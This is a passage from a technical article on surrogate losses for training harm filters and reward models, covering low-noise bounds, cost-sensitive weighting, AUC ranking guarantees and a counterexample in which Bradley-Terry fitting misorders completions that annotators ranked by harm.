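The square root in the bound comes from completions with harm probabilities close to one half. Wrong decisions about them add little surrogate loss per unit of excess error. Passing the insult adds 0.1 nats per unit, whereas passing the weapon instructions adds 0.55. If completions with probabilities near one half are rare, a large excess error must include mistakes on clearer cases, which add more surrogate loss per unit, so the bound is tighter.

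The low-noise condition, also named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, makes this precise. For some constants $c$ and $\beta\ge 0$, and every $t>0$,

$$\Pr\left(0 < |\eta(x)-\tfrac12| \le t\right) \;\le\; c\,t^{\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means fewer completions have a harm probability close to one half. Bartlett and colleagues prove a tighter bound under this condition. In the form Ko and colleagues give for the logistic loss, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss to the power $(1+\beta)/(2+\beta)$. If $\beta=0$, the condition rules nothing out and the power is one half, which gives the square root again. If harm probabilities are spread evenly around one half, $\beta$ is 1 and the power is two thirds. As $\beta$ grows, the power approaches 1 and the bound approaches a linear one. Developers can benefit without knowing $\beta$, since training doesn't depend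 on it.

The condition also affects how many labels training needs. Ko and colleagues prove that the excess error of their networks shrinks like $n^{-(1+\beta)/(3(2+\beta))}$ with $n$ labels, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving this error bound takes about 64 times as many labels when $\beta$ is close to 0, and this multiple falls towards the factor of 8 mentioned earlier as $\beta$ grows.

The constants in these theorems are usually unknown, but we can calculate them when no harm probability is close to one half. In the running example, the insult has the probability closest to one half, with $\theta=0.2$. Every wrong decision therefore adds at least $\psi(0.2)/0.2 \approx 0.1$ nats of excess loss per unit of excess error, so the excess error is at most 9.9 times the excess loss. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.1 percentage points, the excess loss can now be as high as 0.0001 nats,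 two hundred times the earlier limit. If every harm probability were below 0.1 or above 0.9, the factor of 9.9 would fall to 2.2.

We don't know whether harm labels meet the condition with a useful $\beta$. Labels for everyday requests probably do. Labels for role-play, drugs or violence in fiction seem less likely to, because annotators often disagree about them. Qwen gave its guard model a "controversial" category, which suggests that such cases are common.

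### When harm is rare

Suppose that 1% of a language model's outputs are harmful and that annotators agree about every one. A filter that never flags anything has an error rate of 1%. At an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the general logistic bound allows an error rate of 20%, so we can't use it to show that the trained filter is better than no filter. That would require an excess loss below 0.00005 nats. The low-noise bound is tightest when labels are unanimous, as they are here, but it still allows an error rate of 2.9% at 0.02 nats.

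A low average loss is weak evidence here too. A model that gives every output a 1% harm probability misses every harmful output, yet its average logistic loss is 0.056 nats, far below the 0.289 nats of the best possible model in the running example.

A filter with a low guaranteed error rate can still miss many harms. For example, a filter with an error rate of 0.1% makes 1,000 wrong decisions on a million outputs. If 10,000 of the outputs are harmful and all the errors are missed harms, the filter misses one harm in ten.

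The logistic loss also has a weakness with rare events, which Zhang illustrates with a biased coin. If annotators would label a certain kind of completion harmful once in 1,000 times, a model that gives harm zero probability is wrong 0.1% of the time, and a model that gives it a 90% probability is wrong 99.9% of the time. But the first model's expected logistic loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a label that sometimes occurs, while the second's is 2.3 nats. Given enough data, maximum likelihood would choose the second. The expected squared loss is lower for the first model, at 0.004 compared with 3.24 for the second. A network with finite scores never gives harm exactly zero probability, so the problem is milder in practice, but a few confident misses can still dominate the average loss.

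Disagreement among annotators makes the error rate an even worse target. If the 1% of labels that are harmful all fell on completions with harm probabilities below one half, the Bayes-optimal classifier would never flag anything, so it would miss every harm despite having zero excess error.

### Unequal costs

The error rate treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which few developers would accept. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed harm costs 9. If a completion is harmful with probability $\eta$, passing it has an expected cost of $9\eta$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $1-\eta$. Blocking therefore has the lower expected cost when $9\eta > 1-\eta$, that is, when $\eta > 0.1$. Scott (2012), in *Calibrated asymmetric surrogate losses*, scales the costs to $1-\alpha$ for a miss and $\alpha$ for a false alarm, so that the threshold is $\alpha$.

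With this threshold, the filter should block the frank answers about drug doses (kind C), which have a harm probability of 0.30. The average cost is 2.70 for passing one and 0.70 for blocking one. Blocking them raises the error rate from 12.95% to 22.95%, which is worse than the 19.45% of a filter that never flags anything, but lowers the average cost per output from 0.83 to 0.33. Blocking every output would have an average cost of 0.81, slightly less than that of the most accurate classifier.

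The loss determines whether a developer can usefully move the threshold after training. At its minimum, the hinge loss gives kinds C and D the same score of $-1$, so no threshold separates drug advice from everyday help. The filter must either block both, at a cost of 0.81, or pass both, at a cost of 0.83. Under the logistic loss, a harm probability of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of $\log(1/9) \approx -2.2$, and a threshold there separates C, which scores $-0.85$, from D, which scores $-3.89$.

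### Weighting the loss before training

Another remedy is to build the costs into the loss. Scott multiplies the loss on harmful examples by $1-\alpha$ and the loss on benign examples by $\alpha$, here 0.9 and 0.1. For a completion with harm probability $\eta$, the expected weighted loss is, up to a positive factor, the ordinary expected loss of a completion with harm probability

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\eta}{(1-\alpha)\,\eta+\alpha(1-\eta)}.$$

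This formula turns C's 0.30 into 0.79 and D's 0.02 into 0.16, and it turns the threshold of 0.1 into one half. The best scores then have the right signs for the new costs:

| Kind | Harm probability | Cost if passed | Cost if blocked | Hinge | Weighted hinge | Logistic | Weighted logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 8.55 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 2.94 | 5.14 |
| B | 0.60 | 5.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 2.60 |
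| C | 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.70 | $-1$ | 1 | $-0.85$ | 1.35 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-3.89$ | $-1.69$ |

Weighting adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to every logistic score, which has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold. For the hinge loss, weighting changes what the model learns, since C and D now have different scores.

Scott proves that a loss is classification-calibrated exactly when its weighted version is calibrated for the corresponding costs, and that a version of the $\psi$-transform then bounds the excess cost instead of the excess error. For the weighted hinge loss, the excess cost on Scott's scale is at most the excess weighted loss. For the weighted logistic loss, the bound still grows with the square root of the excess weighted loss.

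Developers also use weights to correct for imbalanced data. With 1% of outputs harmful, a weight of 99 on each harmful example gives the two classes equal total weight. A filter that never flags anything then has a weighted error rate of 50%, so a bound of 20 points on the weighted excess error is informative. But the weights also lower the threshold to a harm probability of 0.01. If a missed harm is really nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter will wrongly block everyday help with a harm probability of 0.02. Scott warns that weights tuned for imbalance generally don't match how bad each kind of error actually is. Oversampling has the same side effect. A model trained on a half-harmful sample but used where 1% of outputs are harmful learns logistic scores that are too high by $\log 99 \approx 4.6$.

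Scott's uneven margin losses separate the two purposes. Before any weighting by cost, they use $\varphi(s)$ for harmful examples and $\tfrac1\gamma\varphi(-\gamma s)$ for benign ones. With the hinge loss and $\gamma=2$, the loss on a benign example reaches zero at a score of $-\tfrac12$ instead of $-1$, while the loss on a harmful example still reaches zero at 1. The factor $1/\gamma$ cancels the steeper slope that $\gamma$ produces at zero, so the costs still determine the threshold. For a convex $\varphi$ with a negative slope at zero, $1/\gamma$ is the only factor that does this. Some earlier support vector machines treated this factor as a separate parameter to tune.

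Costs can also differ between completions, since missing weapon instructions is worse than missing an insult. Scott's *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* gives conditions under which a bound still exists, and versions of the hinge and exponential losses meet them. These bounds need assumptions about the distribution and contain unknown constants, so we can't calculate figures from them like those above.

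### Proper losses and later thresholds

Weighting fixes the costs before training. A developer who doesn't yet know them, or who supplies one model to customers with different policies, needs harm probabilities instead. A loss $\ell(y,q)$ on a stated probability $q$ is proper if stating the true probability minimises its expected value:

$$\eta\,\ell(+1,\eta)+(1-\eta)\,\ell(-1,\eta) \;\le\; \eta\,\ell(+1,q)+(1-\eta)\,\ell(-1,q)\quad\text{for all } \eta \text{ and } q.$$

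A loss is strictly proper if stating the true probability of harm gives a lower expected loss than stating any other probability. Log loss and the squared difference between the stated probability and the harm indicator are both strictly proper.

A reward model produces a score, so we also need a link function to convert between scores and probabilities. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, study such combinations and work out exactly how proper losses relate to classification-calibrated ones. For a differentiable margin loss, the only conversion that can make the loss proper is

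$$q = \frac{\varphi'(-s)}{\varphi'(s)+\varphi'(-s)}.$$

For the logistic loss this equals $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For the hinge loss it equals one half at every score between $-1$ and $1$, so the score carries no information about the probability.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, weighting the loss by the costs of errors before training leads to the same decisions as training with a proper loss and then choosing a threshold based on those costs. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, prove that this equivalence can fail for small model classes, where weighting sometimes does better. They don't recommend weighting in general, because a model trained for one set of costs is harder to adapt to another.

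Thresholding also requires accurate probabilities near the threshold, and a small excess loss doesn't guarantee them. Suppose a model gives a harm probability of 9% to completions whose true harm probability is 15%. Its excess logistic loss on them is only 0.019 nats, but with a threshold of 10% it passes them all. The expected cost of passing each one is 1.35, compared with 0.85 for blocking it. A developer can correct a consistent underestimate like this by choosing the threshold on held-out labels, if the completions that should be blocked have higher scores than those that should pass.

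## Why correct classification does not guarantee correct ranking

Moving a filter's cut-off helps only if the scores are in the right order, and reinforcement learning uses the order directly. The usual measure of order is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random harmful completion has a higher harm score than a random benign one, with ties counted as half. A perfect order has an AUC of 1, and a constant score has an AUC of 0.5. Bipartite ranking is the task of learning such an order from harmful and benign labels.

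### The best possible order

When two completions with harm probabilities $\eta > \eta'$ get different labels, the first is the harmful one with probability proportional to $\eta(1-\eta')$, and the second with probability proportional to $\eta'(1-\eta)$. The first quantity is larger by $\eta-\eta'$, so it is better to give the first completion the higher score. For the frank answer about drug doses (0.30) and everyday help (0.02), the two quantities are 0.294 and 0.014, so when their labels differ, the drug answer is the harmful one 95% of the time.

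A score that increases strictly with the harm probability $\eta$ ranks the output more likely to be harmful higher in every pair, so no other score has a higher AUC. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) states this result for any strictly increasing transformation of $\eta$. The log-odds, half the log-odds and $2\eta-1$ therefore all have the same AUC.

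Uematsu and Lee reach the same conclusion in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about statistical tests. For any false alarm rate, the filter that catches the most harm blocks the completions with the highest likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a completion is among harmful outputs than among benign ones. This ratio increases strictly with $\eta$, so a score that orders completions by $\eta$ is the best available at every cut-off. This is useful to a developer who has not yet chosen a cut-off.

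Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* that neither the AUC nor the scores that maximise it depend on the overall share of harmful outputs, $p$. Oversampling harmful examples therefore leaves the ideal ranking unchanged, although it can ruin a filter's cut-off.

The share does matter when one score has to rank several categories of harm. Lukasik and colleagues show that maximising a sum of AUCs, one per label, gives each label's probability a weight proportional to $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$, where $\pi$ is the share of outputs with that label. If 1% of outputs are labelled as weapons content and 10% as insults, a 10% chance of the first label counts as much as a 91% chance of the second. The weights depend on how rare each harm is, not how bad it is, although a developer might approve of the result in this example.

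### The running example

The exact minimisers of the logistic and hinge losses both classify all four kinds of output optimally, so they have the lowest possible error rate, 12.95%. Their rankings differ because the hinge minimiser scores both A and B at 1 and both C and D at $-1$.

For each kind of harmful output, we take the share of benign outputs that score lower, plus half the share that score the same. The AUC is the average of these values, weighted by each kind's share of the harmful outputs.

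| Kind | Harmful share | Benign share | Benign below, plus half of ties (logistic) | Product | Benign below, plus half of ties (hinge) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.80425 | 0.0382 | 0.78425 | 0.0373 |
| B | 0.0600 | 0.0400 | 0.78300 | 0.0470 | 0.78425 | 0.0471 |
| C | 0.0750 | 0.1750 | 0.67550 | 0.0507 | 0.38150 | 0.0286 |
| D | 0.0120 | 0.5880 | 0.29400 | 0.0035 | 0.38150 | 0.0046 |
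| Total | 0.1945 | 0.8055 | | 0.1394 | | 0.1175 |

Dividing each total by $0.1945 \times 0.8055 = 0.1567$ gives an AUC of 0.89 for the logistic score and 0.75 for the hinge score. The logistic AUC is the highest possible, and it is below 1 because annotators disagree, so they label some everyday help "harmful" and some weapon instructions "benign".

A pair of outputs in the wrong order has a loss of $|\eta-\eta'|$, and a tied pair has half that loss. Averaging these losses over all pairs and dividing by $2p(1-p)$, the probability that two random outputs have different labels, gives the AUC shortfall, the gap between a score's AUC and the highest possible AUC. The tie between weapon instructions and insults lowers AUC by only 0.6 points, because both kinds of output are rare. The tie between drug advice and everyday help lowers it by 13.4 points.

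The ranking is worse if A to D score 1, 2, $-2$ and $-1$, as in the earlier example, because both pairs are then in the wrong order rather than tied. Each loss doubles and the AUC falls to 0.61, while the error rate stays at 12.95%.

### How ranking error depends on the training loss

The logistic loss avoids this problem because its best score reveals the harm probability. Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, works out how good the ranking must be when training stops short of the minimum. The result covers proper losses, those for which stating the true probability is optimal, if they also penalise wrong probabilities strongly enough. A loss is $\lambda$-strongly proper if stating $q$ when the true probability is $\eta$ raises the expected loss by at least $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\eta-q)^2$. For any such loss,

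$$\text{AUC shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2}{p(1-p)\sqrt\lambda}\,\sqrt{\text{excess loss}}.$$

If a model puts two completions in the wrong order, its errors on their probabilities must add up to at least $|\eta-\eta'|$. The AUC shortfall is therefore at most the average error in the model's predicted probability, divided by $p(1-p)$. The average error is at most the square root of the average squared error, and strong properness bounds the average squared error in terms of the excess loss.

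The constant $\lambda$ is 4 for the logistic and exponential losses and 8 for the squared loss with scores between $-1$ and 1. For the logistic loss, the bound becomes $\sqrt{\text{excess loss}}\,/\,(\sqrt2\,p(1-p))$. The hinge loss is not proper, so the theorem does not apply to it. Agarwal notes that support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, have sometimes ranked well in practice. A trained model rarely reaches the exact minimum, so its scores need not take only two values, but the theory does not guarantee that their order is correct.

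The factor $1/(p(1-p))$ makes the bound weak when harm is rare:

| Harmful share $p$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ | Bound on AUC shortfall at an excess loss of 0.02 nats | Excess loss needed for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.0000125 |
| 19.45% | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.0000049 |
| 1% | 101 | 10.1 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 100 | 0.0000000002 |

An AUC shortfall cannot exceed 1, so the bounds for harmful shares of 1% and 0.1% give no information. Some of the growth in the bounds reflects a real difficulty, because when harmful outputs are rare, a model can rank them poorly with little excess loss. The earlier model that gives every output a 1% harm probability has an excess loss of only 0.056 nats, but its AUC is 0.5 when an AUC of 1 was possible. With a harmful share of 0.1%, the same failure adds only 0.008 nats.

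Giving the two classes equal total weight removes the factor. Agarwal cites a proof by Kotłowski and colleagues that the AUC shortfall is at most twice the square root of the excess of this balanced logistic loss, whatever the value of $p$. But the weights depend on $p$, which developers have to estimate. Each missed harm also adds far more to the balanced loss, so it is harder to bring the excess down to a given level. The weights would move a filter's threshold, but they do not change the best ranking.

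Agarwal also proves a tighter bound under a low-noise condition, in which the power of the excess loss rises from one half towards two thirds. This condition limits how many completions have harm probabilities close to each other, whereas the one for classification limits how many have harm probabilities close to one half. The running example does not meet the ranking condition at all, because 60% of its outputs share the same harm probability.

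### Training on harmful–benign pairs

Training can also target the order directly. We pair each completion labelled harmful with each one labelled benign and apply a convex loss to the difference between their scores, $\varphi(f(x)-f(x'))$. The labels determine which completion should score higher, so nobody has to compare the two.

For completions with harm probabilities $\eta$ and $\eta'$ and a score difference $d$, the expected loss is proportional to

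$$\eta(1-\eta')\,\varphi(d) + \eta'(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-d).$$

This has the same form as the expected loss for a single completion, but a negative slope at zero is no longer enough to make a convex loss work. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves this. In that paper, a loss is consistent with AUC if, for every distribution, driving the average pair loss to its minimum also drives the AUC to its maximum. A consistent loss must be calibrated for each pair, so a convex loss must have a negative slope at zero. But calibration is not sufficient, because the hinge loss is calibrated and still not consistent with AUC.

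The score differences are not independent, because among three completions the difference between the first and third is the sum of the other two. For the hinge loss, the best difference is exactly 1 for every pair with unequal harm probabilities (when neither label is certain), and three scores cannot all be 1 apart. For the logistic loss, the best difference is the difference in log-odds, and these differences always add up in this way. Minimising the logistic loss over pairs therefore gives the log-odds of harm plus an arbitrary constant.

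Gao and Zhou's counterexample has three equally common completions whose harm probabilities meet certain inequalities. The values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 satisfy them. The expected hinge losses, leaving out constant factors and pairs of identical completions, are:

| Scores for 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 | Pair 0.4 and 0.5 | Pair 0.4 and 0.7 | Pair 0.5 and 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
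| 0, 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.14 |

The first row has the minimum loss, and it gives the completions at 0.4 and 0.5 the same score. Scoring the second completion 1 above the first would lower the loss on that pair by 0.10. But keeping the third 1 above the second would then put it 2 above the first, which would add 0.12. The tie lowers the AUC from 0.634 to 0.612, and no amount of data would correct it.

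Gao and Zhou proved that a convex loss is consistent with AUC if it is differentiable everywhere, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. Their theorem covers the logistic and exponential losses, the squared hinge loss, and a version of the hinge loss that replaces the kink at 1 with a short curve from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. This smoothed hinge loss is consistent however small $\varepsilon$ is, but the best scores for two completions can be very close. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best scores for the completions at 0.4 and 0.5 differ by only 0.013, so a small fitting error could reverse their order.

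The hinge loss can rank correctly when applied to pairs. In the running example, the scores that minimize it put the four kinds in the right order, each 1 above the next, and the AUC is 0.89, compared with 0.75 from single labels. Gao and Zhou prove that when annotators always agree, the AUC shortfall is at most the excess hinge loss over pairs. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies their results to language models that solve reasoning problems, where each response is either correct or incorrect. Annotators rarely agree that consistently about harm, which is a reason to prefer the logistic loss.

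Pairs also help to explain why the logistic loss ranks well when training uses single labels. According to *Enhanced $H$-Consistency Bounds* (2024), a model's excess logistic loss over pairs is at most twice its excess loss on single labels, if pairs with equal labels count as zero. Only a share $2p(1-p)$ of random pairs have different labels. Dividing by that share and applying the ordinary logistic bound to the remaining pairs gives

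$$\text{AUC shortfall} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{excess loss}}{p(1-p)}}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is now inside the square root. At an excess loss of 0.02 nats and a harmful share of 1%, the bound falls from 10.1 to 2.0, which is still too large to be informative. Gao and Zhou had already found a bound with $p(1-p)$ under the root for the exponential loss. No such bound exists for the hinge loss, because *Enhanced $H$-Consistency Bounds* also proves that minimising the hinge loss on single labels does not always minimise it on pairs.

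### Moving from one metric to another

A score trained on pairs has no natural cut-off, but a developer can choose one afterwards using labelled data. Narasimhan and Agarwal prove in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability* that with the best cut-off, the excess cost on Scott's scale is at most $\sqrt{2p(1-p)\times\text{AUC shortfall}}$. In the running example, a shortfall of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.056, which is 11 percentage points of excess error when costs are equal. Estimating the cut-off from a sample adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the sample grows.

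So a nearly perfect ranking yields a nearly optimal classifier, but the reverse is false. In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) study the general question of how far a model can fall short on one metric when its shortfall on another is small. They find that even optimal accuracy does not guarantee a small shortfall in AUC, because accuracy does not depend on the order of completions on the same side of the cut-off. They also prove that the shortfall in accuracy is at most a multiple of the shortfall in AUC, provided every harm probability is at least $\delta$ away from one half. That multiple grows with $1/\delta$ and with the number of outputs. Narasimhan and Agarwal's bound depends on neither, but it scales with the square root of the AUC shortfall.

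Pu and colleagues also compare AUC with metrics that give more weight to the top of the list, such as normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), in which a harmful output at rank $r$ contributes an amount proportional to $1/\log(1+r)$. Ranking outputs by harm probability maximises both AUC and NDCG, but a small shortfall in AUC can come with a large shortfall in NDCG. The bound on the NDCG shortfall multiplies the AUC shortfall by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. In the reverse bound, the factor grows only like the logarithm of the length or the square of that logarithm.

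Suppose a list has 10 harmful and 990 benign outputs, and the harmful ones occupy ranks 11 to 20. The AUC is 0.990, but the NDCG is only 0.55.

Pu and colleagues' experiment on film recommendations shows a milder version of the same effect. On the MovieLens-1M dataset, a logistic loss on single labels gave an AUC of 0.9047, and a logistic loss on pairs gave 0.9212. A loss computed over whole lists gave a slightly lower AUC than the pair loss (0.9207) but a better NDCG for the first ten films (0.2434 compared with 0.2349). We don't know whether these differences would carry over to harm scores. Pu and colleagues' simulations also agree with the theory, but this is weak evidence because they built the expected error patterns into the simulated models.

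### Errors at the ends of the ranking

The AUC gives every harmful–benign pair the same weight, so a few extreme errors hardly affect it. If 10,000 of a million outputs are harmful, and 1,000 benign outputs score above all the harmful ones but the rest of the order is perfect, the AUC is 0.999. A filter could still work well, since a cut-off that catches every harmful output would block only those 1,000 benign outputs by mistake. But a safety team that reads the 1,000 highest-scored outputs would find no harmful ones.

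Pu and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a single relevant item ranks second as the number of irrelevant items grows. They consider it too extreme to be very informative about practice, because the numbers of positive and negative examples are usually fixed. With harm labels, however, those fixed numbers can be very unequal, which makes the case plausible.

The AUC does not depend on the share of outputs that are harmful, so it is also a poor measure of what fraction of blocked outputs are harmful. For example, a filter might catch 90% of harmful outputs and block 2% of benign ones. If 1% of all outputs are harmful, 31% of the blocked outputs are harmful, but this falls to 4% if only 0.1% of all outputs are harmful, even though the AUC is the same.

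Errors at the bottom of the harm ranking matter more for a reward model. Suppose 10,000 of a million outputs are harmful, and 100 of these score below every benign output while the other 9,900 score above every benign output. The AUC is 0.99, and a filter with a suitable cut-off would miss only 1% of the harmful outputs. But the reward is the negative of the harm score, so the 100 misranked outputs have the highest rewards of the million, and reinforcement learning would make outputs like them more likely.

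A model can also achieve a high AUC by recognising dangerous prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts are dangerous, that half of the completions for these prompts are harmful, and that all other completions are harmless. A model that gives the same high score to every completion for a dangerous prompt, and the same low score to every other completion, has an AUC of 0.997. But it gives every completion for a given prompt the same reward, so reinforcement learning could not use that reward to make the harmful ones less likely.

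## Reward models trained on comparisons between completions

We cannot use a score that only detects dangerous prompts to determine which of two completions for the same prompt is more harmful. Comparisons between completions provide that information directly.

### A comparison as a classification problem

We can treat the pair of completions $(x, x')$ as a single input. Its label $y$ is $+1$ if the annotator picks $x$ as the more harmful one and $-1$ if the annotator picks $x'$. Its score is $d = f(x)-f(x')$, and the loss is $\varphi(yd)$. Swapping the completions flips the signs of both $y$ and $d$, so the loss stays the same.

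Let $\rho(x,x')$ be the probability that an annotator picks $x$. The expected loss for the pair is

$$\rho\,\varphi(d) + (1-\rho)\,\varphi(-d).$$

This is the expected loss for a single completion, with $\rho$ replacing the harm probability and $d$ replacing the score. If the pair were the only one in the data, any calibrated surrogate would give $d$ the right sign. With the logistic loss, the best difference is $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. Minimising the average logistic loss over all pairs fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

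The harmful–benign pairs in the previous section follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the model holds whenever the winner and the loser of each comparison come independently from two fixed distributions. In these pairs, one distribution covers harmful completions and the other benign ones, so the logistic loss recovers the log-odds of harm up to a constant. The model may not hold when annotators compare two completions directly.

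### Rank preservation

Reinforcement learning depends more on the order of the rewards than on their exact values. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that if the learned reward is an increasing function of the true one, the best completion in any sample is the same under both. They call agreement with the true order "order consistency" and treat the Bradley-Terry model as one of several ways to achieve it.

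Their guarantee assumes that annotators order a pair correctly at least half the time, and more often when the true rewards are further apart. A model that matches nearly all of the annotators' choices then orders most pairs correctly. For one choice of constants, the model must match 99.9% of the annotators' choices, and the annotators must be right at least 99.5% of the time on all but a share $\kappa$ of the pairs. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the model orders at least $86\%-\kappa$ of pairs correctly. Adding up the two error rates gives a higher lower bound, about $99.4\%-\kappa/2$. If annotators often disagree about harm, no model can match 99.9% of their choices, so the guarantee does not apply.

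Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) need much less agreement in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They assume that the majority picks the truly more harmful completion in every pair, and that every pair has a positive probability of appearing in the data. They prove that if the loss is classification-calibrated, the score that minimises the average pair loss is rank-preserving, meaning that a truly more harmful completion always gets a higher harm score.

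The proof starts with a sequence of scores whose average pair loss approaches its minimum. By the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the share of comparisons that the scores get wrong also approaches its minimum. The excess over that minimum is the average of $|2\rho-1|$ over all pairs, with correctly ordered pairs counted as zero. There are finitely many pairs and each has a positive probability, so the excess can vanish only if every pair without an even split ends up in the order the majority prefers, which is the true order by the first assumption.

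Nishimori and colleagues also show why a rank-preserving reward is enough. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The best model under that penalty produces a completion with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{-f(x)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the order of the scores is right, less harmful completions get larger multipliers, and expected harm falls.

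### Three completions in the wrong order

A counterexample with three completions shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose a user asks how to shoplift. Completion $a$ is a refusal that insults the user with a slur, $b$ gives detailed advice, and $c$ gives vague advice. Half of the annotators rank them $a, b, c$ from most to least harmful. Another 35% care little about the slur and rank them $b, c, a$. Another 10% rank them $b, a, c$, and the remaining 5% rank them $c, a, b$.

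Annotators compare each pair equally often. The majority considers $a$ worse than both $b$ and $c$, and $b$ worse than $c$. If the true order from worst to best is also $a, b, c$, both assumptions of the theorem hold. The logistic loss is calibrated, so its minimiser should put $a$ first.

| Pair | Probability that the first is judged more harmful | Log-odds | Difference between fitted scores | Fitted probability |
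|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.55 | 0.20 | $-0.37$ | 0.41 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

The fitted scores are 0.23 for $a$, 0.60 for $b$ and $-0.83$ for $c$, so $b$ comes first. Annotators agree almost unanimously that $b$ is worse than $c$, so raising $b$'s score lowers the loss a lot. Putting $b$ above $a$ adds little to the loss, because annotators are nearly evenly split on that pair. The fitted scores have an average loss of 0.579 nats, while any scores that put $a$ level with $b$ or above it have an average loss of at least 0.586. More data would not change the result, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

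Reinforcement learning could then increase harm. Suppose a language model produces $a$ and $b$ 49.5% of the time each and $c$ 1% of the time. With $\tau=1$, training on the fitted reward raises the share of $a$ to 57% and lowers the share of $b$ to 39%, while that of $c$ rises only to 3%. If $a$ is much more harmful than $b$, expected harm increases.

The squared, exponential and hinge losses also fail to recover the majority order in this example. The squared and exponential losses put $b$ first, and the hinge loss ties $a$ with $b$, one unit above $c$. More generally, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that a fitted reward can contradict the majority order even when annotators compare all pairs equally often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the theorem covers rewards that are linear in fixed features and a broad class of convex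 losses, including the logistic loss. For each of these losses, some set of annotators leads to a reward that contradicts even a unanimous judgement. The scores in the shoplifting example are unrestricted, so linearity does not cause the failure there.

### The missing condition

The gap is in the step that uses the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which concerns the lowest loss that any function of the input can reach. The input here is a pair, and an unrestricted function of the pair could take the three values in the log-odds column, for an average loss of 0.520 nats. Differences of scores cannot take all three values because they have to add up, as in Gao and Zhou's counterexample. If the first two rows of the table are right, the third must be 3.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.60. The lowest average loss that scores can reach is therefore 0.579 nats, and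 the theorem does not cover a sequence whose loss never gets closer to 0.520 than that.

The proof is valid if we add the condition that a single set of scores can produce, or come arbitrarily close to producing, the best difference for every pair at once. If the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss meets this condition because its best differences are the differences between the true scores. The exponential loss also meets it, with differences half as large. The squared loss generally does not, because its best difference is $2\rho-1$, and the values for $(a,b)$ and $(b,c)$ need not sum to the value for $(a,c)$.

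Some nonconvex losses meet the condition with much weaker assumptions. Nishimori and colleagues designed their method for wrongly labelled comparisons and train language models with two such losses, the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss. The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at margin $-1$ to 0 at margin 1 and is flat on either side. Any difference of 1 or more is equally good for a pair that the majority orders that way, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are optimal for all three pairs. The sigmoid loss approaches the same result as the scores move further apart. The theorem therefore holds for both losses, although training might not find the minimum of a nonconvex loss. A convex calibrated loss cannot level off in this way, because the loss on the minority's labels grows at least in proportion to the difference.

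If annotators agreed on every pair and their judgements formed a consistent order, the logistic loss would also recover that order. Without dissenting labels, widening the gap between correctly ordered scores would never increase the loss, which would approach zero as the scores moved apart.

### Triangle-curl

A simple sum shows whether the log-odds of the comparisons can be differences of scores. Let $\ell(x,x')=\log\frac{\rho(x,x')}{1-\rho(x,x')}$. For any three completions, the curl is

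$$\ell(x_1,x_2)+\ell(x_2,x_3)+\ell(x_3,x_1).$$

If $\ell$ is a difference of scores, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is $0.20+2.94-0.41\approx 2.74$.

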